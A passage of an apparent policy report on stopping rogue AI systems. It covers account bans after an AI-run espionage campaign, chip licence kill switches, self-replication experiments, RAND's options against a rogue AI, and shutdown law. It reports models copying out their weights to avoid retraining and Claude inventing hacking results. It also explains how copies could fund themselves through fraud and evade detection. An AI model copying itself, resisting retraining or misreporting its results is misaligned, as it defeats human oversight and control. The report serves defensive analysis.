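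METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but has not yet published a second edition. It has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on much more private data. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evidence on all four companies is now about nine months old, and METR had expected rogue deployments to become more robust well before now.

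### Closing a hostile operator's accounts

A hostile AI may also run on known machines, because many attackers use a model that a company hosts. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

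Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to get in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. At the upper end of both ranges, one person could keep 24 such sequences going at once.

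Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified authorities and affected organisations. The bans cut off the group's access to Claude, which had been doing most of its work. No single victim could have done this. Anthropic could also see Claude's activity against many targets, so it could warn organisations that might not have noticed an intruder.

Closing the accounts did not remove the intruders from the victims' networks. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams, and in one operation Claude had created an extra account as a way back in. Each victim still had to remove the intruders itself. The group also kept its attack software, which mostly connected standard security tools to the model. The group could have tried to connect those tools to another company's model without Anthropic knowing, because Anthropic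 can see only how people use Claude.

Claude's mistakes helped the defenders because the operators had to check its results. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. Responders should not count on newer models making the same mistakes.

### Models that no vendor can switch off

Anthropic could close the accounts because every request passed through its servers. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, the model's developer would have had no account to close and no records to search, and would probably never have learned of the attack.

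The AI Kill Switch Act would not change this. The developer of a downloadable model could shut down the copies it hosted, but every downloaded copy would keep working. In the MIRI paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that preventing the use of a powerful model is very difficult once malicious actors or the public have its weights. They would restrict the open release of high-risk models. They also list two technical remedies, models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, but judge that neither has even a working prototype.

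The same property can help defenders. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack, and no vendor could have cut off its access.

Responders can still stop a hostile open-weight model if they can find the machines it runs on and the machines' owners cooperate. A cloud provider can close the attacker's account, or police can seize a computer. Neither is likely if a government runs the model in its own data centre. The victims can then only block the attack at their end, as they would with human hackers whom the police cannot arrest.

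### Chips that need a renewed licence

Some researchers want to build an off switch into AI chips, so that it would work even if the machine's owner refused to help. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. The chip counts the computation it does and, when it reaches the limit, shuts down or slows down until the operator obtains another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that someone can deliver the licence on a physical device such as a memory stick, so the chip does not have to be online.

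For example, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a licence for 6 × 10²⁰ operations in about a week. If the licensing authority stopped issuing renewals, every chip running at full speed would stop within a week, and about half would stop within three and a half days if their licences had started at different times. A chip running at half speed could last two weeks, because the licence limits operations rather than time.

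This would be too slow for an incident like July's, in which the agents spread across Hugging Face's clusters in less than a day. A one-hour licence would be short enough, but every licensed chip, including those in hospitals and banks, would then stop working if the licensing service failed for longer than an hour.

A licence also covers everything running on a chip, whether legitimate work or a rogue system. If a rogue agent were running on a bank's servers with a stolen password, the bank would keep renewing the licences because it wouldn't know the agent was there. Once the bank knew, it could turn off the servers itself. Chip licences would therefore add little when the owner is willing to help. They would be more useful against an owner who refused, or against somebody running stolen chips.

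No such system is in general use, although parts of it exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, points out that Nvidia's H100 chip already has security features that could support controls of this kind. Manufacturers could add some controls by updating the firmware, the software closest to the hardware, without redesigning the chip. CNAS suggested starting with chips exported to countries where buyers were likely to divert them. According to Axios, CNAS thinks today's versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that the countries able to obtain such chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced chip.

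*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design, with thousands of separate security blocks in each chip. Each block would check for a current licence and stop essential operations if it did not find one. Anyone tampering with a chip would have to defeat a great many blocks instead of one. But a forged licence that satisfied one block might satisfy them all, so the secret key used to sign licences would need extremely good protection. The design is also for future chips, so those already in data centres would keep running without it until their owners replaced them.

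### Shutting down data centres in an emergency

In an appendix to their paper, Barnett and colleagues discuss emergencies in which the authorities have to stop a dangerous AI system quickly. They consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down a system confined to data centres. The authorities would first have to find the system's hardware, for instance by tracing its internet address. In an optimistic case, they would find a few data centres and switch them off. A system running on large numbers of personal computers would be far harder to find and stop.

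Many of the tools for an emergency would also support MIRI's proposed halt to advanced AI development. Barnett and colleagues rate each tool's technological readiness as high (there are no technological hurdles), medium (putting it into practice would take significant effort) or low (nobody has a working prototype, or important details are undefined).

| Measure | Readiness, 2025 | How it could help in an emergency |
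|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Shows which sites have enough chips to run the system |
| Inspect and monitor data centres | High | Confirms that the chips are there and have stopped |
| Restrict or switch off chips at the data centre | High | Stops the system |
| Gather AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium | Leaves fewer sites to search and shut down |
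| Protect model weights from theft | Medium | Prevents someone from restarting the system elsewhere |
| Build chips that verify their own location | Low | Reveals chips that someone has moved |
| Build chips that enforce limits themselves | Low | Works without the owner's cooperation |
| Restrict use through software | Low | Blocks particular kinds of work while the rest continues |

A measure can be rated "high" without being in place. Governments face no technical obstacle to registering every large shipment of AI chips, but nobody has compiled a register for responders to consult. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because it will get harder the longer governments wait. They cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

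One plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that world leaders will take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. Governments would deal with the emergency first and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. They might switch the chips off completely or allow only work that inspectors could verify. That assumption about world leaders seems realistic, but the plan leaves responders to manage the emergency with whatever lists and switches already exist.

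### Who could misuse an off switch

A switch that can stop a rogue AI can also stop a hospital, a rival company or another country's economy. A government that controlled chip licences might withhold them from a newspaper it disliked, or threaten to withhold them from another country during a trade dispute. Foreign customers might then prefer chips that need no licence, which would leave more computing power that the switch could not stop. Criminals or a rogue AI might also try to steal the signing key to keep their own chips running, or to disable the licensing service and hold every licensed data centre to ransom.

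A primer from CNAS (2024) acknowledges that designers can build control mechanisms into chips in desirable or undesirable ways. Its desirable example is the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which allows only legitimate operating software to run and so helps deter theft. A well-known undesirable example is the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting US agencies obtain the keys. Few people wanted to buy a telephone that the government could unlock, and the project failed.

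Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would significantly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. They also count extreme concentration of power among the dangers of AI, and an off switch controlled by one government could contribute to that.

Designers can divide control of the switch by requiring cryptographic approval from several parties before chips can run, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests. Suppose five countries hold keys and renewing a chip's licence requires three of them. No single country could cut off its rivals, but stopping a dangerous system would require three countries to refuse renewal. If renewal required all five, any one country could stop the system once its licences ran out, but could also threaten to refuse renewal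 to win concessions from the other four.

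## What could be done once copies have spread

Responders can switch off a machine only if they know about it and can reach its owner. In 2024, METR researchers Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes described how an AI system might prevent both. In their "rogue replication" threat model, copies of the system run on computers that nobody has linked to it, earn enough to cover their costs and evade attempts to shut them down.

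### How copies could support themselves

The process starts when model weights leave the developer's control, because someone steals, leaks or openly releases them, or because the system copies them out itself. Agents running on those weights then operate without human direction. They earn money, spend it on computing power, run more copies and put those to work. Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to the agents becoming numerous enough to do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

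Rogue AI copies could earn money through email fraud, which involves posing as a manager or supplier and asking for a payment. A 5% share of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A small but capable model can run on one A100, a data centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. At that price, $200 million a year would pay for about 11,000 to 23,000 copies.

It may be easier to stop copies from spending money on chips than to stop them from committing fraud. Police have struggled with email fraud for years, but anyone who wants thousands of chips has to get them from a limited number of suppliers, who can check their customers' identities. Copies could instead break into other people's computers, but every victim would have a reason to look for them. More copies also leave more traces.

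Authorities would have the best chance before the copies started to multiply. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a case where only a small group has the weights. Authorities might be able to stop the group from sharing them further, but verifying that nobody had already made another copy would be extremely difficult.

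### Evidence that models can replicate

Evidence from 2025 on whether AI models could replicate on their own was mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two studies from that year. The study by Pan and colleagues gave weak support to the idea, while the one by Black and colleagues, which tested many of the separate skills involved, gave weak evidence against it. Neither showed a system that kept replicating without help while acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

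Experiments at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, have since demonstrated more of the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers instructed models to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there.

| Model | Attempts it refused | Success in the other attempts |
|---|---|---|
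| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 19% | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of an open-weight Qwen model instead, while Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. In one run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade thinks shutting down an agent spread across borders like this would be a "jurisdictional nightmare".

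However, the servers were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the defences a real company would have, and the researchers told the model which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips, since only a small share of internet servers have such chips. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes another AI worm that had ready-made tools to help it copy itself and completed a full attack about 37% of the time.

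In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from spreading across much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and television boxes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test on eight cloud computers set up to behave like such devices. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in its July investigation, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete individual steps but could not combine them. If they keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

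GLM-5.2 installed a far smaller model rather than a copy of itself, according to a Chinese report on the experiment, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The smaller model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights) and probably could not have carried out the attack. But the researchers found that small models got better at the installation when earlier copies left them notes, with success rising from 45% to as much as 84%. Copies might therefore improve as they spread, without anyone retraining them.

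Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objects that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents and instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. These are good reasons not to expect an outbreak soon, but they matter less over a few years, because many real household devices also have poor security and an attacker can instruct a model to spread.

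There is little evidence that a model would try to spread without being told to. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In other experiments, models did sometimes copy out their weights after learning that their developer would replace or retrain them. A person could easily instruct a model to spread, so the first self-sustaining copies may well come from a hostile operator. Developers have nonetheless relaxed their rules on replication. In 2026, Anthropic removed replication from the list of abilities that trigger a higher level of safeguards, and OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to hold back a release.

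### A nuclear pulse from space

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by the physical scientist Vermeer (2025), examines what the United States could do if such copies became a catastrophic threat. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and the paper considers three that could have worldwide reach and that one country might carry out alone at short notice. It assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent danger to humanity and the US government.

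The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, the pulse could create 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small electronic components. A more powerful weapon would not help much, because the strength of the pulse levels off.

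The main difficulty is area. A single detonation at the right height would affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of these, directly beneath it, would receive more than 75% of the maximum strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If responders needed a strong pulse over 10% of it, the number of detonations would be

(150,000,000 × 0.10) / 100,000 = 150

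The 10% is only an example. If the copies could be anywhere on land, the same calculation would give 1,500. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that survived the first few might have time to prepare for the rest.

Even 150 detonations might not destroy the computers running the AI. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, which would reduce those 500 volts to 50. Large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings, and *The Closing Window* reports that some have shielding specifically against such pulses. Power lines are particularly exposed, so a pulse could leave the AI's computers intact while cutting off the electricity that hospitals and emergency teams depend on. Data centres with their own generators could keep running.

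Vermeer lists four conditions for the plan to make sense. The pulse has to do enough damage to electronics, and there have to be enough suitable weapons and missiles. The attack has to hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting it. Other nuclear powers also have to refrain from retaliating, even though the attack would look to them exactly like the start of a nuclear war. It is extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If responders knew where the copies were, they could cut the power to those sites instead.

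### Cutting off the internet

The second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI could not spread further or coordinate its copies. The internet has no central switch. Its traffic depends on a routing system, a naming system and physical links, and each would be hard to shut down globally for different reasons.

The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separate networks, which announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. These announcements determine the route data takes. A small group of very large providers connects most of the other networks, and if they all stopped announcing routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these providers are probably outside the United States, so the US government could not simply order them all to stop. Automatic systems that monitor routing would also detect the change and might reverse it,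 and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks in the meantime.

The naming system turns a web address into the numerical address that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central directories, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this system the more practical target. However, networks keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. An AI could also avoid lookups by saving the numerical addresses it needed, in which case it would keep its access while people lost most of theirs.

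The physical links are the cables and the buildings where networks connect. There are more than 1,000 of these buildings and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, but traffic is very unevenly distributed among them, so disabling the 10 or 20 busiest buildings and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. The rest could still travel by satellite or over private links owned by large technology companies. Cutting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country.

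A partial network shutdown might still help by slowing the copying of weights. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second but 11 days at a megabit per second. The smaller messages that copies use to coordinate would get through at either speed.

None of this would remove a copy that was already running. Responders would have to find and delete those copies without the internet, while banks, hospitals and power companies also tried to manage without it. A shutdown that came too late, as the blocking of Slammer's traffic did, would add this damage and prevent hardly any further spread.

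### AI that competes with AI

Vermeer thinks the third option, using AI tools against the rogue system, is more likely to work than the others, but it is also the most speculative. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible to use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

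An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI would have to break into computers, spread without waiting for permission, and adapt when the rogue AI fought back. These same abilities make the rogue AI hard to stop. A hunter that needed human approval for each action might be too slow to win, but letting it act freely would release a second system that people might be unable to recall. Vermeer suggests that it may be impossible for a hunter to be both strong enough to win and safely under human control.

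Designers could build a kill switch into the hunters, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to turn them off. A kill switch in the vermin could also fail, because the vermin would have to change themselves to survive in unfamiliar computers. A version that happened to lose its kill switch would survive an order to stop, and could then multiply without competition from the others.

A program released to remove rogue copies could cause disruption of its own, as a much simpler one did in August 2003. The Nachi worm entered computers infected by another worm, Blaster, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged networks, including the US Navy's, and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Its author had, however, programmed it to delete itself the following year.

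The hunters would have a significant advantage in computing power, because governments and companies could give them whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to rely on many hijacked machines. Owners, such as hospitals, could also agree beforehand to give hunters the access they needed, so the hunters would not have to break in. These hunters could be much more limited, because they would not need the ability to attack computers whose owners had refused access.

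Vermeer also considers using the options in sequence. AI tools would hunt the copies first, an internet shutdown would then contain any they missed, and a nuclear pulse would be the last resort. The order matters because the tools need working networks to reach the copies, and a pulse might destroy the computers they run on.

### The measures left out, and two earlier outbreaks

The RAND paper deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though Vermeer considers both likely to be critical. It also excludes strikes on power plants and high-powered microwave weapons, which would be hard to use worldwide. Advance planning could allow many countries to act locally at the same time, which is more promising than one country acting alone. This would still be difficult for governments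 meeting the problem for the first time, like the simulated government in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which faces a global attack by rogue agents.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected machine checked a list of 250 web addresses a day for instructions from the worm's creators. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses first. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other top-level domains. The group had only a few weeks to get organisations around the world to cooperate, and largely succeeded.

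In its 2011 review, the Conficker Working Group called keeping the worm's authors from controlling infected machines its greatest success, and its inability to clean up those machines its greatest failure. The success was incomplete, because in April 2009 the worm's authors passed an update directly between infected computers. Six years after the group cut off the worm's instructions, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

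The Conficker worm did little harm without instructions, so for most purposes people could tolerate a million infected machines. AI copies might not need instructions. Cutting them off from one another would make it harder for them to share work, but each could still decide what to do next. Responders would therefore have to remove a much larger share of the copies to get a comparable result.

Luck played a larger part in containing the WannaCry worm in 2017. On 12 May the worm began locking files on Windows computers and demanding payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. That afternoon a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed an unregistered web address in the worm's code and bought it for about $10, mainly to track the worm. New copies checked whether the address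 existed and stopped if it did, so his purchase unintentionally disabled them.

The switch did not unlock any files, and it worked only on machines that could reach the address. Copies could still spread inside the network of a hospital that had disconnected from the internet as a precaution. If a similar discovery stopped a rogue AI, a hasty internet shutdown could disable that protection. Even after the discovery, a WannaCry variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

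Discovering a flaw in one copy would help most if all the copies were identical, because they would share it. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can evolve as they reproduce, and that those in the experiments adapted to narrow niches. A model can also reduce its mutation rate to zero, which no living organism can do, and that might limit how far it evolves. A large model does not yet have the resources to reproduce by training its offspring, so it would more likely spread as exact copies, though these could still behave differently if they kept different notes.

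### A large model compared with a worm

Conficker and WannaCry could run on almost any vulnerable Windows computer, but far fewer computers could hold a large model. The weights of the Qwen model that Claude and GPT installed take up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Security specialists in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. A hospital might well notice such a transfer, but an AI company might not, because it moves files of that size every day.

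The most capable models are larger still. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 63 H100s, a more powerful data centre chip. Renting all 63 would cost about $160 to $250 an hour, so the $200 million a year that could support thousands of small copies would pay for between 90 and 145 installations of this size. Each installation could handle many tasks at once. But with so few of them, in places with a lot of power and cooling, investigators would have a realistic chance of finding them. Chip licences, if they existed, could stop the ones running on stolen chips.

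Small models would be much harder to find and much less useful to a rogue system. The Anthropic researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. 量子位 gives its speed as 0.39 tokens a second, so an answer of about 300 words would take 17 minutes. A real network of hijacked devices once included more than 2 million machines, enough by the researchers' calculation to run about 133,000 copies with the combined computing power of about 40 H100s. Renting that much computing power would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give.

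Such a network would be a nuisance, and perhaps a good hiding place, but a poor base for competing with governments that control entire data centres. It would grow slowly, with Zhou and Freeman expecting a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, the network would take 51 days to grow from 15 devices to 2 million. Responders would have far longer to act than they had with Slammer, but the owner of a television box has no security team, and many cheap devices never receive security updates. Judging by Conficker, some copies would remain for years.

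UK AISI says the harm from replicating agents could range from something like a very persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks. The harm from a particular outbreak would depend largely on how capable a model can be and still run on unmonitored hardware. Small models are improving quickly, so this may be different in two years.

Responders would not need to find every copy to make an outbreak shrink. They would need each copy to produce fewer than one successor, on average, before somebody removed it. If a is the number of attempts a copy makes each day, s is the share that succeed and T is the number of days before removal, the average number of successors is

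R = a × s × T

A copy that makes one attempt an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, as one Qwen model did at the last stage of the Palisade tests, would produce a successor about every 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, enough time for about 14 successors. If repairs and better passwords cut the success rate to 0.3%, each copy would produce only 0.7 successors in 10 days, and the outbreak would die out even if detection were no faster.

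Better passwords do not affect copies that rent their computers, so banks and cloud providers would have to make each copy earn less than it costs to run. A model on a single A100 costs between $24 and $48 a day to run.

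## Who may decide, and how quickly

A bank can close a fraudster's account, and a cloud provider can stop renting out a machine, without government permission. Officials are needed when the company refuses, hesitates or does not know it has a problem. They then need legal authority over the machine and enough evidence to justify using that authority.

### When Washington ordered a model off

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw leading AI models, although they had not gone rogue. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It ordered the company to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it announced the same day that it was disabling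 the models for everyone.

The department relied on export control law, which governments normally use to keep sensitive technology such as advanced chips from foreign buyers. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says no government had used it before to restrict access to a frontier model. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The department let some vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

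Officials can therefore get a cooperative company to withdraw a product within hours. But the same order would have done little about a rogue agent inside Anthropic. It restricted who could use the models, so the company's American staff could have kept running them.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order also hurt the people defending computer networks, who lost access to the models too. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted way to assess a model's risks and the lack of proportionate remedies when officials find a problem. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the letter arrived. An executive order that month instead set up a voluntary 30-day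 period in which companies can share their most advanced models with the government.

### A power written for the purpose

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to keep a way to stop their systems. Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it, but would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

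The secretary could act if a system interfered with a lawful order to shut it down, hid what it was doing from a monitor, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. The secretary could also act if a system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. Only the last of these requires deaths or financial damage, so the secretary could act against a system that had obtained its own weights and done nothing else.

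A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These rules favour speed, which is right for an emergency, but the bill sets no date by which an order must end.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test of an unreleased model. The government could reply that the bill defines structured testing as taking place in "a controlled environment", and that another company's servers don't fit that description. It could also point out that a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold. Congress could explicitly cover internal models so that nobody has to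 settle these arguments during an emergency.

At the end of November the bill was still in committee. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. LawAI, a research institute, recommends building the necessary legal authorities and information channels now while avoiding overregulation in the short term. That seems sensible, because an unused shutdown power costs companies little.

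### Cloud providers and machines abroad

The bill would cover a cloud company that sold access to a covered model and earned enough from it, but apparently not one that only rented out the machines. US prosecutors could ask a judge for a warrant instead. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used one to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of computers running Microsoft's email software, without asking the owners first. This was about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the hackers had used, and the FBI did not repair those flaws or look for other malicious software. Such a warrant is useful for cleaning up known machines, but less useful for keeping up with a system that moves every few hours.

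The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president a much broader power, which is to close wire communication facilities after proclaiming that there is a war or a threat of war. No president has used it to shut down the internet, and lawyers would probably dispute whether a rogue program with no country behind it is a threat of war.

The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply. This power covers what companies sell in the European Union, so withdrawing a model from sale there would not stop a copy running in Texas.

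Responders usually need the host country's help to act against a machine abroad. Members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, keep contact points open day and night so that police can quickly ask one another to preserve evidence. The treaty does not let one member switch off computers in another, and China and Russia have not joined. If a government runs the system and refuses to stop it, no foreign official or court can compel it to. In practice, officials and courts also cannot force the shutdown of a downloaded model on a machine that nobody has found.

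### Committees facing a simulated attack

Officials with all the necessary powers could still use them against the wrong target. Smith and colleagues explored this in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which they ran four times, starting in spring 2025, and reported on that October. In each two-hour run, a different group played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

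The groups first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks had taken place worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems around the world and had started taking over factories.

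The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI was, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that these responses were incompatible, since a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help with a joint shutdown.

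They did find some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. An emergency plan could start with these, because responders could take them before identifying the attacker. Participants who feared further attacks favoured more aggressive action, so a quick estimate of what the attacker could do next might prevent an overreaction.

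Every group doubted that the United States could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. Participants did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to unplug them safely, and the companies that made many of the robots might be abroad. Some suggested physical switches, since a compromised robot might not respond to a command sent over the network.

Many participants in RAND's exercise thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue agent was responsible, because it had already spread so widely. This is weak evidence that containment would fail in reality. RAND decided in advance how far the agents would spread, and scripted agents cannot make mistakes that defenders could exploit. To estimate the chance of containment, researchers would need to test real defenders against real agents on a closed network, and the result would apply only to agents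 about as capable as those tested.

The exercise is better evidence about how people make decisions. All four groups struggled to work out who was to blame, although their members had different backgrounds. RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs and recruited many people with an interest in AI, so other officials might have behaved differently. Still, Hugging Face and OpenAI were also slow to establish who was responsible for the July intrusion.

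A smaller simulation in Washington in April 2025 began with less certainty. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes how participants, playing US agencies and foreign governments, received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Further reports suggested foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual", and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case. This is one person's impression, but even an incomplete plan could usefully set out who checks the intelligence and who can call the company.

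AI companies hold exercises too, but their executives' exercises seem to focus on the aftermath of a catastrophe rather than on containing it. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry think a major event will happen within 6 to 12 months. The planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI said that it works through a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. The companies' security teams may well rehearse containment separately.

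### A task force without stated powers

President Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. They will mainly coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, but will also consult AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

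Trump did not say what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Direct access to the president could save hours in an emergency. But a coordinating group cannot make a company do anything unless the law gives that power to the president or one of the agencies involved. None of the group's four leaders is from the Department of Homeland Security, which houses the main civilian cybersecurity agency and would issue orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. The week before, Trump had said AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to largely police themselves.

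### Deadlines measured in days

Governments can act only on incidents they know about. Several laws now require AI developers to report serious ones, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares some of the deadlines. The table lists these and two other 15-day limits beside the times from real incidents.

| Time | Incident or deadline |
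|---|---|
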